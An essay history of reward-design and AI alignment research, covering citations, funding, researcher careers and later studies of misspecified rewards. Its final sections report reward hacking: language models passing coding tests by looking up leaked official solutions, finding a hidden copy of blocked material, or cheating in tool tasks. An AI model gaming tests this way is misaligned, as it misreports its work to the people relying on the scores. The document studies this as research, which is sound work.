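Relevant papers also go uncited within the alignment literature. Everitt and colleagues listed about 210 works on AGI safety and related subjects, and devoted a section to how an agent might learn the right values. They left out Dewey's 2011 paper on learning what to value, though they cited a later article he wrote with Russell and Max Tegmark. The absence of Singh and Sorg is therefore weak evidence that Everitt and colleagues had never heard of them, since even a review this long can omit such a relevant paper by a writer it cites elsewhere.

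Gaps in the citations are better evidence of what people thought was relevant. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues divided their related work into inverse reinforcement learning, teaching, and the principal–agent problem. Reward design did not fit any of these, perhaps because they thought of it as a way to make agents perform better, which is how Sorg had described it.

### Where the two literatures met

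The two literatures had begun to connect by June 2016. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) surveyed 170 papers, according to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024). They discussed the delusion box and other theoretical work on wireheading, and they also borrowed an idea from research on intrinsic motivation and reversed it.

Empowerment measures how much an agent's choice of actions can affect the state it ends up in. Formally, it is the largest possible mutual information, in bits, between the agent's future actions and its future state. An agent that can reliably move to any of eight squares has log₂ 8, or 3 bits, of empowerment, while an agent locked in a single square has 0. Researchers often used empowerment as an intrinsic reward because agents that maximise it do sensible things, such as picking up keys, even without a task.

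Amodei and colleagues suggested penalising empowerment instead. They wanted a cleaning robot to avoid positions where it could easily do damage, such as standing among sensitive electronics with a bucket of water. They also explained why a simple penalty would fail. A button that cuts the power to a million houses gives an agent just 1 bit of empowerment, because the agent can only press it or not. The penalty for being near the button would then be a third of the penalty for being free to move among eight squares. An agent might also break a vase to remove the option of breaking it later.

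Researchers who want a robot to explore would reward its influence over the world, while those who worry about side effects would limit it. The mathematics is the same for both, so each group could learn from the other's failures.

Amodei and colleagues wrote that there was less earlier work on wrong objectives than on safe exploration or on changes between training and use. The shaping theorem was seventeen years old by then, but it doesn't address a mistaken base reward, the case they cared about most. They suggested that research might be lacking because an agent may have to be quite sophisticated before it can hack its reward in a dangerous way. If so, researchers with agents on a 6×6 grid had little reason to study the danger, regardless of what they had read.

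The 2017 paper drew much more directly on reward design research. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues took their definition of the designer's problem from Singh, Lewis and Barto, and credited Sorg and others with studying how to compute a good reward. They explained that the earlier work dealt with a limited agent, whereas in their own "the *system designer* is the bounded agent". A designer who makes mistakes will write a reward that differs from what they want, even if the agent has no limits.

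That explanation is hard to write without having understood the earlier work, so this citation is strong evidence that the work was read. The later paper also corrects the impression left by the 2016 paper, because it acknowledges that a limited agent may do better with a reward other than the true one. All four people who wrote the 2016 paper also worked on the later one, but their question had changed. They now needed a model of how a person writes a reward, and the reward-design researchers had one.

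By the following year, reinforcement learning research was also citing alignment work. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a survey of the field, described both papers by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in its discussion of reward learning. It presented the first as a proposal for the "value alignment problem" and reported that the method in the second reduced the chance of reward hacking. Readers could learn about these methods as ordinary reinforcement learning without taking a view on superintelligence.

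The safety review of the same year did not cite Singh or Sorg, but it did cite *Inverse Reward Design*, which cites both.

### Different words for the same two scores

Researchers usually start looking for earlier work with a few search terms, and these groups used different ones. Each work below distinguishes the score used to judge the agent from the score the agent learns from.

| | Score that judges the agent | Score that the agent learns from |
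|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, 2009 | Fitness function | Reward function |
| Sorg, 2011 | Designer reward function | Agent reward function |
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | True objective function | Objective function |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017 | True reward function | Proxy reward function |

Someone searching for "proxy reward" in 2017 would have had trouble finding Sorg's thesis, and a search for "fitness function" would mostly have returned work on evolution. The name of the problem also changed, from Sorg's "optimal reward problem" to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' "reward design problem."

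Keyword searches can also suggest false links. The review by Everitt and colleagues cites a 2017 paper by Warnell and others with "Interactive Agent Shaping" in its title, but that paper is about training an agent with human feedback and has little to do with the 1999 theorem. The review mentions it because 15 minutes of such feedback were enough to teach an agent the Atari game Bowling.

### What a citation database counts

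Crossref is a registry where publishers record their articles and, often, the references in them. In April 2026, its record for the 2010 journal article by Singh, Lewis and colleagues showed 55 references, including the bicycle paper, and 273 works that cited the article.

The article's 55 references show what the researchers thought relevant in 2010. Since then, 273 works have cited it, and that number can still grow. The count shows how much other people have used the article, but not whether they work on robotics, animal behavior or the risks of superintelligence, or whether they discuss the article at length or mention it once in a list.

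The count of 273 works citing the journal article also omits *Inverse Reward Design*, the paper that did most to bring the two literatures together. *Inverse Reward Design* instead cites "Singh et al. (2010)", a symposium paper with the same title as the one from 2009. The team published closely related work at least three times in two years, and a citation of one version doesn't count toward the others.

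Smaller inconsistencies can also cause errors in automatic reference matching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list the boat race account under Amodei and Clark, while Everitt and colleagues list it under Clark and Amodei. The playroom paper by Chentanez, Barto and Singh comes from a 2004 conference, but Sorg dates it to 2005, when the proceedings appeared, as do Singh and colleagues.

A larger problem is that alignment writers published much of their work online. The reference list in Everitt and colleagues' safety review includes blog posts by Paul Christiano, essays by Yudkowsky on LessWrong, and a computer game about making paperclips. Sorg's list has only one entry with a web address, Sutton's statement of the reward hypothesis. A database of journals and conference proceedings would therefore cover most of what Sorg cited but miss a good part of what the alignment writers were reading.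 It would also miss anything reward-design researchers read on those sites but did not cite.

At least two of the researchers Sorg cited had encountered the alignment writers' concerns by 2011, the year he finished his thesis, although his bibliography contains no work about those concerns. Littman, who co-authored seven of the works in the bibliography, and Schmidhuber, who was the sole author of six, both answered Kruel's questions about dangerous AI that year.

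## Funding and careers: who paid and who crossed over

Researchers usually name their sponsors and grant numbers in a paper's acknowledgements. For U.S. public grants, the number often leads to a short abstract in which the researchers explain what they plan to do and why it matters. These abstracts show which questions about reward sponsors funded.

### Grants for curiosity and competence

The National Science Foundation (NSF) and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, funded the playroom work by Chentanez and colleagues. The NSF made two awards with the same abstract, one to the University of Massachusetts and one to the University of Michigan. Grantome, a website that reproduces federal award records, has a copy of the abstract.

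In the abstract, the researchers complained that people had to hand-tune learning algorithms for one isolated problem at a time. They wanted agents that would build reusable skills out of curiosity. They promised better control of complex systems and wrote that it was important to increase the power of machine learning "as rapidly as possible". They did not discuss what might happen if a more powerful learner pursued the wrong goal.

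The format of the abstract partly explains this. NSF asks reviewers to judge proposals on "intellectual merit" and on "broader impacts", which means benefits to society. Applicants therefore have a strong reason to list benefits but no obvious place to put a warning.

Barto's next NSF award in this area ran from 2007 to 2009, according to Neurotree's *Andrew G. Barto*, a list of his federal grants. It was a Small Grant for Exploratory Research, which NSF capped at $200,000. In the abstract, *Building Blocks for Creative Search*, Barto divided creative work between a generator, which proposes things, and a tester, which evaluates them. He wrote that the tester should be "a good surrogate for the primary objective function", since the real objective is often difficult or expensive to consult. Of all the abstracts, this one comes closest to describing specification risk, because the surrogate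 corresponds to a written reward and the primary objective to what the designer wants.

Barto hypothesized that a smart generator and a smart tester would complement each other, but a good generator can also find worthless designs that a mediocre tester scores highly. If one design in a thousand is worthless but gets a perfect score because of a fault in the tester, a generator that tries 10 designs has about a 1 percent chance of hitting one. If it tries 5,000, the chance is over 99 percent, so the more thorough search almost always ends with a worthless design at the top. The abstract describes both the generator and the tester, but Barto presented them only as a way to produce creativity.

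The largest of these American awards was funded by the 2009 stimulus law. Grantome lists it as $1,199,997, for July 2009 to September 2013. Lewis's *complete curriculum vitae* (2020) lists the investigators as Lewis, Singh, John Laird and Thad Polk, all at Michigan. They planned to put agents into computer-generated worlds that neither the agents nor the researchers had seen before. External rewards would be unpredictable there, but the agents could earn plenty of intrinsic reward, for example from surprise. In the longer term, the investigators expected their designs to serve as the "brains" of robots and software in emergency and military services, among others.

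An agent that works for long periods in unfamiliar places, partly for intrinsic rewards, resembles the kind Dewey warned about five years later. The investigators proposed to test whether their agents were flexible, robust and autonomous, but not whether intrinsic rewards might lead an agent to do something other than what an emergency service wanted.

### Military sponsors

In their 2009 paper on where rewards come from, Singh and colleagues thanked the Air Force Office of Scientific Research for supporting Singh and Barto, and the Office of Naval Research for supporting Lewis. Singh, Sorg and colleagues thanked both offices and the National Science Foundation in a 2010 journal article.

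The Navy grant, N000140310087, dates from fiscal year 2003. Lewis lists two projects that could match it. One ran from November 2002 to October 2005, with $675,000 shared by Michigan, Carnegie Mellon and NASA, and the other ran from October 2005 to April 2009, with $806,000. Going by their titles, both aimed to make it cheaper to model how people think and behave, for uses such as designing interfaces and planning workloads. If either is the right one, the Navy helped pay for a theory of reward through a grant meant for more practical research.

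The Air Force had been involved since the beginning of the field. Andrew G. Barto says he arrived at UMass Amherst in 1977 as a postdoctoral researcher. He joined a project to assess a hypothesis by Air Force scientist Harry Klopf that single neurons seek pleasure and avoid pain. The 2009 paper's Air Force grant dates from fiscal year 2008, so the Air Force was still supporting Barto's work on reward three decades later.

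Only one of the awards on Lewis's list has the optimal reward problem in its title. NSF gave him and Singh that award, worth $200,000 for 2011 to 2013, through a scheme for early and untested ideas. Sorg finished his thesis on the problem in 2011.

### Robots that play

The European Union spent considerably more on intrinsic motivation. Its IM-CLeVeR project ("Intrinsically Motivated Cumulative Learning Versatile Robots") ran from January 2009 to April 2013. *IM-CLeVeR*, a summary of EU data, puts the total cost at €7,726,783, of which the EU paid €5,899,884. Gianluca Baldassarre at Italy's National Research Council in Rome coordinated the project. The council's share was €1,681,479, according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. Six other institutions took part, including Schmidhuber's institute, IDSIA. Barto's 2012 chapter lists the Italian council as his second affiliation.

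The researchers planned to study monkeys, children and adults, and to reproduce the results in a humanoid robot called iCub. According to *IM-CLeVeR*, a summary by the coordinating institute, ISTC-CNR, the robots would first acquire skills by themselves, like children at play, and then reuse them on tasks set by outside users.

With this division, the robot does not have to choose between its curiosity and its owner's task at the same moment. But somebody still has to specify the task, and a robot that has learned skills such as opening boxes has more ways to satisfy a badly worded request than one that has learned nothing.

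### Safety in Barto's earlier grants

NSF had already paid for safety work in Barto's laboratory. Neurotree lists 18 awards to him that began between 1984 and 2007, on subjects from rabbit reflexes to how infants learn to reach. One, from 1995 to 1998, went to Barto and the roboticist Roderic Grupen, who proposed to build a robot's behaviour from a small set of well-designed controllers. The robot would learn how to combine them, but the researchers would rule out "irrelevant or unsafe alternatives" before it started exploring.

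Another award, from 2000 to 2002, was for "Lyapunov Methods for Reinforcement Learning". Control engineers use the work of the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov to prove that a system will settle down. In 2002 Theodore Perkins and Barto published "Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning", which applied the idea to learning agents. The designer finds a quantity that measures how far the system is from its target state, and allows the agent only those actions that reduce it. The agent can learn which of these actions earns the most reward, but it must reach the target state whatever it learns.

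In the five-square corridor, the method can stop the endless loop between B and C even when the 0.5 for entering B is part of the base reward, which potential-based shaping could not do. Suppose the quantity is the distance to the bottom, which is 3 in A, 2 in B and 1 in C. Each move has to reduce this distance, so the agent can only go down and has to finish, although the reward is still wrong.

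The designer needs to know where the system should end up and have a reliable way to measure how far it is from there. That is realistic for a pendulum or an aircraft, but much harder for a machine that is supposed to make people happy. Still, the work is evidence that NSF would pay for safety, since Barto's group asked for money to make learning agents safe in the control engineer's sense and NSF provided it.

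The agency also funded a project that slightly resembles Hibbard's plan to reward machines for human happiness. From 2007 to 2011, Beverly Woolf, Barto and others worked on tutoring programs that would detect students' boredom, frustration and other states using a camera pointed at the face, a pressure-sensitive mouse, a skin-conductance glove and posture sensors. The programs would search for ways of teaching that kept students engaged. A program rewarded only for the sensor readings might learn to entertain students instead of teaching them. The researchers also planned to measure how much the students' performance improved, which gave them a way to check the sensor readings.

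### The Singularity Institute's budget

Yudkowsky's organisation, the Singularity Institute, received a few hundred thousand dollars a year around 2009, mostly from private donors. Its largest donor in those years was Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal. For comparison, the table shows average yearly spending on four of the projects described above.

| Sponsor and project | Period | Total | Average per year |
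|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Naval Research, cognitive models for interface design | 2005–2009 | $806,000 | $230,000 |
| NSF, flexible and autonomous agents | 2009–2013 | $1.2 million | $280,000 |
| NSF, the optimal reward problem | 2011–2013 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| EU, IM-CLeVeR | 2009–2013 | €5.9 million | €1.4 million |

The Singularity Institute was small, but it was not poor by the standards of one professor's research group. It had more money each year than NSF was spending on the optimal reward problem by name. The groups differed more in how they spent their money than in how much they had. A university grant mostly pays for graduate students, who run simulations and need publications to find their next job. The institute paid for a few salaries, a public conference and a lot of writing. Its donors did not require experiments, and it had no laboratory.

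The two groups also had to persuade different people to fund them. NSF sends proposals to other researchers for review, so anyone who wanted a grant in 2009 to study machines escaping human control would have needed the approval of others in the field. The field's most prominent panel on the subject had just expressed scepticism. Yudkowsky had to persuade only a handful of donors, who mostly came to him because they were already worried.

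### New money from 2015

In January 2015 Elon Musk promised $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which published an open letter on AI that month. In July the institute announced about $7 million in grants to 37 projects, chosen from nearly 300 applications. The charitable funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) contributed about $1.2 million of the $7 million.

Several projects dealt directly with the designer's problem. Russell received a grant for "Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning", and Owain Evans received one for work on inferring human values from behaviour. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, received $250,000. None of the lead investigators belonged to the group around Barto and Singh, although one, Bas Steunebrink, worked at IDSIA.

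The larger change for reward-design researchers came a year later, in August 2016, when Open Philanthropy gave $5,555,550 over five years to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, headed by Russell. That is about $1.1 million a year, or eleven times the yearly value of NSF's award for the optimal reward problem. When Berkeley announced the centre, it named Singh as one of the co-principal investigators, who share responsibility for a grant. Another was Bart Selman, who had co-chaired the sceptical panel of 2009.

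Singh is therefore the clearest case of a reward-design researcher who joined a project funded out of concern about advanced AI. His name on the announcement shows that by 2016 he was willing to be publicly associated with the problem, and that Russell thought his expertise was relevant to it. It doesn't show how much of the money went to Michigan or how much of his time it paid for.

Lewis, Singh's closest collaborator, did not follow him. Lewis's list of grants through May 2020 includes nothing from the Future of Life Institute or Open Philanthropy. He and Singh shared another NSF award, $500,000 for 2015 to 2018, to combine reinforcement learning with deep learning. Lewis also took the theory of limited agents they had worked on together back to psychology, with $200,000 from the Templeton World Charity Foundation to study how people could make better decisions within their mental limits.

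### People who moved

Scott Niekum is the best example of a researcher who moved from reward design to alignment. In 2010 he was a student in Barto's laboratory, where he used genetic programming to evolve reward functions. He later taught at the University of Texas at Austin, where he worked on robots that learn from human demonstrations, and then returned to Massachusetts to run a laboratory for safe and aligned learning in robots. His work now starts without the correct score that his student papers assumed.

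He came to alignment through inverse reinforcement learning, as Russell had. Researchers who try to learn a reward from a person's behaviour soon have to ask whether they have learned the right one, a question that never arises in a search for a reward with a known score. This suggests that a researcher's choice of technical problem can lead to the alignment question, whether or not they have read any of the warnings.

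Mark Ring moved in roughly the other direction. He wrote his 1994 doctoral thesis on agents that keep learning throughout their lives. In 2011, when he and Orseau published the delusion box paper, one of the main papers on wireheading, he was at IDSIA, which had EU money for intrinsically motivated robots. That money did not necessarily pay for the paper. In 2015 Ring returned to his thesis topic when he founded Cogitai, a company working on agents that learn continually from experience, with Singh and the computer scientist Peter Stone. Sony invested in it the following year.

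Laurent Orseau went from a research institute in Paris to DeepMind, where he kept working on the theory of safe agents and published with Stuart Armstrong in 2016. Few other early theorists of wireheading found an employer that had both people building learning agents and people worried about them.

Shane Legg is one reason DeepMind was such a place. He had written his thesis on machine superintelligence at IDSIA, and the Canadian branch of the Singularity Institute gave him a $10,000 prize for it. He co-founded DeepMind in 2010. Thiel was one of its first investors, so he was funding both warnings about advanced AI and an attempt to build it. Legg later co-wrote "AI Safety Gridworlds" (2017).

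Michael Littman moved into research funding. NSF's *AI pioneers Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton win 2024 Turing Award* quotes him in 2025 as director of the division for information and intelligent systems, which had issued Barto's award for creative search and Michigan's stimulus grant. The article credits Barto's work with chatbots, better chip layouts and a "multibillion-dollar industry", but does not mention safety.

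### Money as an explanation

Funding explains fairly well why reward-design researchers worked on what they did. NSF and the EU wanted agents that could learn new skills without hand-tuning, and the Michigan investigators proposed agents that could one day work in emergencies. A student who joined one of these groups in 2009 would find a simulator, a salary and a list of promised results, all for work on making agents more competent. Nobody offered comparable support for studying mistaken objectives until 2015.

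Funding is a poor explanation for why the papers say so little about mistaken objectives, because researchers could have written a paragraph on the subject without a sponsor. Singh and colleagues included the usual disclaimer in 2009 that their opinions were not necessarily those of the Air Force or the Navy, and nothing in the abstracts suggests that a sponsor would have objected to a warning. Sorg, whose research group depended on these grants, raised the problem of badly defined goals in his thesis but chose to set it aside.

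Differences between sponsors also do little to explain why researchers rarely wrote about what might go wrong with a reward. If American military and civilian agencies had discouraged the subject, researchers with other sponsors should have written more about it. The IM-CLeVeR researchers had European civilian funding, but they promised much the same thing as their American colleagues and gave no more attention to these problems.

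The timing also counts against money as the main cause of the change. Russell was warning about misaligned objectives in 2014, before Musk's donation and two years before the Berkeley centre existed. The Future of Life Institute could fund him in 2015 because he had already decided the problem was worth working on. For Singh the order is less clear, since he joined the centre when the money arrived. The grant may have prompted his interest or let him pursue one he already had. By then he had also seen deep reinforcement learning master Atari games and Go, which could have changed his mind even without a grant.

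## Later work that tested or joined the two lines

*Inverse Reward Design*, the 2017 paper that took its definition of the designer's problem from Singh, received funding linked to both lines of research. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thanked Russell's new centre at Berkeley, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, along with the Air Force office that had supported Barto and Singh. They kept the distinction between the designer's objective and the agent's reward, but no longer assumed that the designer had got the reward right.

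### A written reward as evidence

In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where possible. She expects only grass and dirt, so her reward leaves out lava. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive into lava. Their robot treats the written reward as a clue to what Alice wants, and takes account of the environment she wrote it for.

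The method starts from a model of how Alice writes rewards. Let w be the true weights on features such as grass, and v the weights she writes down. A robot that follows v in the training environment encounters each feature a certain number of times on average. Call that list of averages f(v). The probability that Alice writes v is then

P(v | w) ∝ exp(β w·f(v))

Here w·f(v) is the true worth of the behaviour that v produces, and β measures how good Alice is at writing rewards. At β = 0 she picks one at random, and at a high β she nearly always picks one that works well. Bayes' rule turns this around to give the robot's belief about the true weights:

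P(w | v) ∝ P(w) exp(β w·f(v)) / Z(w)

Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward Alice could have written. Dividing by it keeps the robot from favouring weights just because they score all behaviour highly.

Suppose each step scores −1 and Alice can write one of two rewards. If she penalises grass, the robot takes a detour over eight squares of dirt. If she ignores grass, it crosses four squares of grass. If Alice minds grass, and each square of it scores a further −3 for her, the detour is worth −8 to her and the crossing −16. If she doesn't mind, they are worth −8 and −4. With β = 0.5, she would write the penalty 98 percent of the time in the first case and 12 percent in the second. If the robot starts by giving the two cases equal probability, seeing the penalty raises the probability it gives to her minding grass to about 89 percent.

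No path in the training environment touches lava, so Alice's opinion of lava could not have affected what she wrote, and the robot's beliefs about lava don't change. If the robot started with even odds that a square of lava is worth −50 or +50, the average is 0, and a robot that maximises expected reward will cross the lava to save a few steps. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore made the robot plan for the worst of a sample of plausible rewards, which leads it to go around the lava.

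"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on grids that were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass in training, with 5 percent lava added for the test. In the harder version, the robot received fifty raw numbers for each square and no definition of lava. It still entered lava less often than a robot that took the reward literally. Both robots did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that knew only the familiar kinds of terrain. The classifier could mistake lava for the target, which misled the literal robot. The other robot had more difficulty inferring the true reward because it had to work from terrain that the classifier had already labelled.

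The worst-case rule also makes the robot avoid good surprises. In the example above, it would go around the lava even if the lava's true value were +50, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admitted that it would avoid an unexpected pot of gold. They suggested asking the designer follow-up questions, an idea that *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) developed. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate reward for each environment and combines them as evidence about a single true reward, which made reward design easier and improved the results.

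A more basic limit is that the formula assumes the written reward works well in the environment the designer had in mind. In the corridor of five squares with a bonus of 0.5 for entering B, a capable agent loops forever even in that intended environment, so under the formula, the loop would count as evidence that the designer wanted it. The boat race has the same problem.

The method could still help if the stronger agent knew that the designer had tested the reward on a weaker one. An agent that starts in C and looks one move ahead goes straight down. If f(v) describes that agent's behaviour, the stronger agent can infer that the designer wanted it to go down. Sorg studied agents' limits to improve their performance, but here knowing those limits would help the stronger agent work out what the designer meant.

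### The same faulty reward with stronger agents

Dewey had argued that reward design gets harder and more important as agents improve. The collected anecdotes could not test this because they rarely compared strong and weak agents on the same reward. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) made that comparison in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulations and trained agents of varying capability on each. They mainly varied the size of the neural network, by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand, but also varied training time, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations.

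In one simulation, the agent controls some of the cars on a motorway, including one that has to merge from a slip road. The true goal is a short average journey time, but the faulty reward function rewards a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge the car, which slowed the others slightly, but larger networks stopped it on the slip road permanently.

A hypothetical example shows why stopping raises the faulty reward. If twenty cars all slow to 28 metres per second to let the last one in, their average speed is 28. If the last car stays put and the other nineteen drive at 30, the average is 28.5, even though the people in the stationary car never finish their journey.

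Pan and colleagues sorted the mistakes in nine faulty rewards into three kinds. For five of the nine, the true reward fell as agents became more capable.

| Mistake | Example | Rewards tested | True reward fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right measures, wrong weights | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 4 | 1 |
| Wrong measure | Average speed instead of journey time | 4 | 3 |
| Right measure, too narrow an area | Speed only near the merge | 1 | 1 |

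There are so few cases that the pattern may be chance, but it makes sense that an agent can do more damage when the reward omits something important than when the reward underweights it.

In four of the five cases, the fall was sudden. Larger networks did no harm up to a certain size, but beyond it the behaviour changed qualitatively, as when the car stopped merging. This makes it hard to predict how a stronger agent will behave by testing a weaker one.

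One exception was the Atari game Riverraid, where Pan and colleagues rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and used the game's own score as the true reward. Larger networks shot less but flew better, and they scored more because they passed more checkpoints. The faulty reward and the true one happened to favour the same skills. Still, some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without doing anything.

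Sorg conjectured that a separate reward loses its advantage as an agent's limits disappear. Pan and colleagues do not contradict this, because he assumed a correct objective and they deliberately used wrong ones. But a designer who took the conjecture to mean that rewards need less care as agents improve would have been wrong in five of these nine cases. The researchers chose which mistakes to test, so this proportion does not show how often ordinary designers would be wrong.

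### Which faulty rewards are safe to maximise

One could try to avoid the problem by writing a reward that is incomplete but never misleading. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when that is possible. They call a written reward and a true reward "hackable" if the two rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, improving an agent's written score can never lower its true one.

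Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1. If the written reward gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, although cleaning those two is truly worth twice as much. If the written reward gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and omits only the kitchen, it is incomplete but safe, because the written and true rewards never rank two sets of rooms in opposite orders.

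The written reward stops being safe once the robot can act at random. For example, one policy might always clean only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and also cleans the bedroom nine times in ten. The written reward is 1 for the first policy and 0.9 for the second, but their true values are 1 and 1.9, so the written reward ranks the worse policy higher.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. If the agent can choose any policy, including random ones, a written reward is safe in their sense only if it ranks all policies as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. Considering only policies that score near the maximum on the written reward does not help. Potential-based shaping is safe in this sense because it does not change how policies are ranked.

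The definition is very strict, since one badly ranked pair of policies is enough to rule out a reward, even if no learning algorithm would move from the better policy to the worse. Skalse and colleagues acknowledged this and called for work on rewards that are probably or approximately safe.

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) measured how often optimising a written reward harder eventually lowers the true reward. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. They generated many small random worlds, each with a true reward and a series of written rewards that differed from it more and more. They then made the agent optimise the written reward increasingly hard. In 19.3 percent of the experiments, the true reward rose at first and later fell.

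They explained the fall with geometry. In a simplified picture, every possible policy is a point inside a fenced field. The true reward increases towards the east and the written reward towards the north-east. An agent that maximises the written reward moves north-east, increasing both rewards, until it meets a fence that runs north-north-west. Following the fence takes it further north than west, so the written reward keeps rising, but the westward movement lowers the true reward. In a real problem the field has many dimensions, and the fences are the limits on what any policy can do.

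The picture suggests stopping the agent before it turns a corner that could lower the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues gave a stopping rule that provably avoids this fall, but the designer has to know roughly how wrong the written reward might be, and stopping early can miss real gains. They also found that the fall was less severe for short-sighted agents, which is consistent with the corridor example.

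People do not choose rewards at random, so 19.3 percent is not an estimate of the chance that a real reward will go wrong. A person's mistakes could be milder than random ones, or could all be biased in the same direction.

### Reward hacking in recent language models

Companies now train language models with reinforcement learning to write software and use tools, often rewarding them for passing automatic tests. A model can pass a test without doing the work. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,810 successful attempts at such tasks to see how the models had passed. Other language models judged each attempt and counted a violation only when there was evidence that the model had knowingly used a shortcut that affected its score.

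The largest differences were on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks. Many of the violations there came from a setup mistake that left the official solution in the project's stored history, where a model could look it up. The table gives the share of tasks with a violation, counting only tasks that the models being compared had passed.

| Model | Tasks | With a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
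| Anthropic's Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Anthropic's Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

The rise seems to fit Dewey's prediction, while the fall seems to contradict it. The exclusion of failed tasks explains only a little of the fall. A model that no longer looks up the answer may fail the task, which is then left out, but on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed, Fable 5 still had a violation rate of 67 percent. Luo and colleagues were more worried that the models had not all had the same access to the stored history and the internet, so they did not credit the fall to better alignment.

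Even with identical access, these figures could not test Dewey's claim as directly as the traffic simulation did, because Pan and colleagues kept the reward the same while making the agent stronger. A company changes the training between commercial models, and may well change the rewards because of what the last model did. A falling rate is therefore consistent with the claim that an uncorrected mistake becomes more dangerous as agents get stronger, provided that people correct mistakes faster than models start exploiting new ones.

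*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) provides a closer comparison. It tested models on tasks with tools and recorded how often they cheated. DeepSeek-R1-Zero cheated in 13.9 percent of cases. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such tests, the rate was 0.6 percent for DeepSeek-V3, the model that was trained with further reinforcement learning to produce R1-Zero. This suggests that the difference comes from training rather than size, but it is only one pair of models, and the survey draws no general conclusion about scale. In the same benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 never cheated and succeeded at 88.5 percent of tasks, while GPT-4o cheated in 0.9 percent of cases and succeeded at 79.5 percent, so a more capable model does not always cheat more.

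The opportunity to cheat also greatly affects how often a model does so. Luo and colleagues recount that the evaluator METR found OpenAI's o3 hacking its reward in 30.4 percent of attempts on one set of tasks and 0.7 percent on another, possibly because the model could see the scoring code in the first set. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which planted loopholes in 21 text games, found that how often a model cheats in one setting does not predict what it does in another. A single number may therefore be a poor measure of a model's tendency to hack rewards.

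When Luo and colleagues repaired some of the tasks, one repair blocked the command that a model had used to read the protected material but left a copy elsewhere on the machine. In a new trial, a model found the copy in one of seven attempts. Blocking one route was not enough, so they had to remove the information itself. Karl Sims and other researchers who bred simulated creatures had faced a similar difficulty.

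### How people write rewards

Most of these experiments started from a mistake that the researchers had planted or found. Other studies looked at how designers come to make mistakes. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), W. Bradley Knox and colleagues developed eight simple checks for a reward function and applied them to 19 papers on self-driving cars. They found several recurring kinds of problem in work from leading conferences and journals.

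One of the checks concerns how much danger a reward permits. Suppose a successful trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. Despite the seemingly severe penalty, a car that crashes on one trip in ten and succeeds on the rest earns 4 on average, more than a car that stays parked. Driving scores higher than staying parked whenever the car crashes on fewer than one trip in six. Sorg's designer in 2011 forgot to penalise driving on the shoulder, whereas this designer included a penalty for crashing but made it far too small.

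In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92 percent had designed their latest reward by trial and error. They then asked 30 experts to train the best agent they could in a small version of Singh's world of food and water, where the goal was to spend as many steps as possible without hunger. The experts set four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not, and chose the learning algorithm and its settings.

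Of these experts, 53 percent wrote a reward whose best policy was clearly not what they wanted, even though the world was a 4×4 grid and they knew exactly how the agent would be scored. They chose these faulty rewards by hand, whereas in the 2009 searches a program discarded the rewards that kept agents at the water.

Booth and colleagues think many experts misunderstood how a reinforcement learner uses reward numbers. These experts graded each situation by how good it seemed, so being hungry but not thirsty might get a middling grade. But a reinforcement learner adds up the grades over time, so an agent that can collect a middling grade on every step may do better by staying at the water than by making the trip for food.

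Also, 68 percent of the experts had fitted their reward too closely to one algorithm or its settings. Booth and colleagues confirmed the problem by testing 5,196 rewards on agents that differed in learning rate or in how much they discounted the future. Some rewards that worked very well for one agent worked badly for another, and the rankings of the rewards for different agents were largely unrelated. This is close to a test that Sorg and colleagues did not report, in which a far-sighted agent receives the reward that suits a short-sighted one. Sorg had stressed that the best reward depends on the agent, and Booth and colleagues found that designers who ignore this can choose rewards that work badly for other agents.

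They saw their results as support for inverse reward design, because experts evidently write rewards that are only hints about the goal. But a robot would be wrong to assume that those rewards lead a perfect planner to the right behaviour, since half of them do not even in the 4×4 grid. The robot would have to model the learner that each expert had been watching.

Booth's co-authors included Scott Niekum, who as a student had evolved reward functions for the same environment. Michael Littman had also returned to reward design. In 2022, he and two colleagues looked for rewards that an agent can learn from quickly, accepting only those whose best policy was the intended one.

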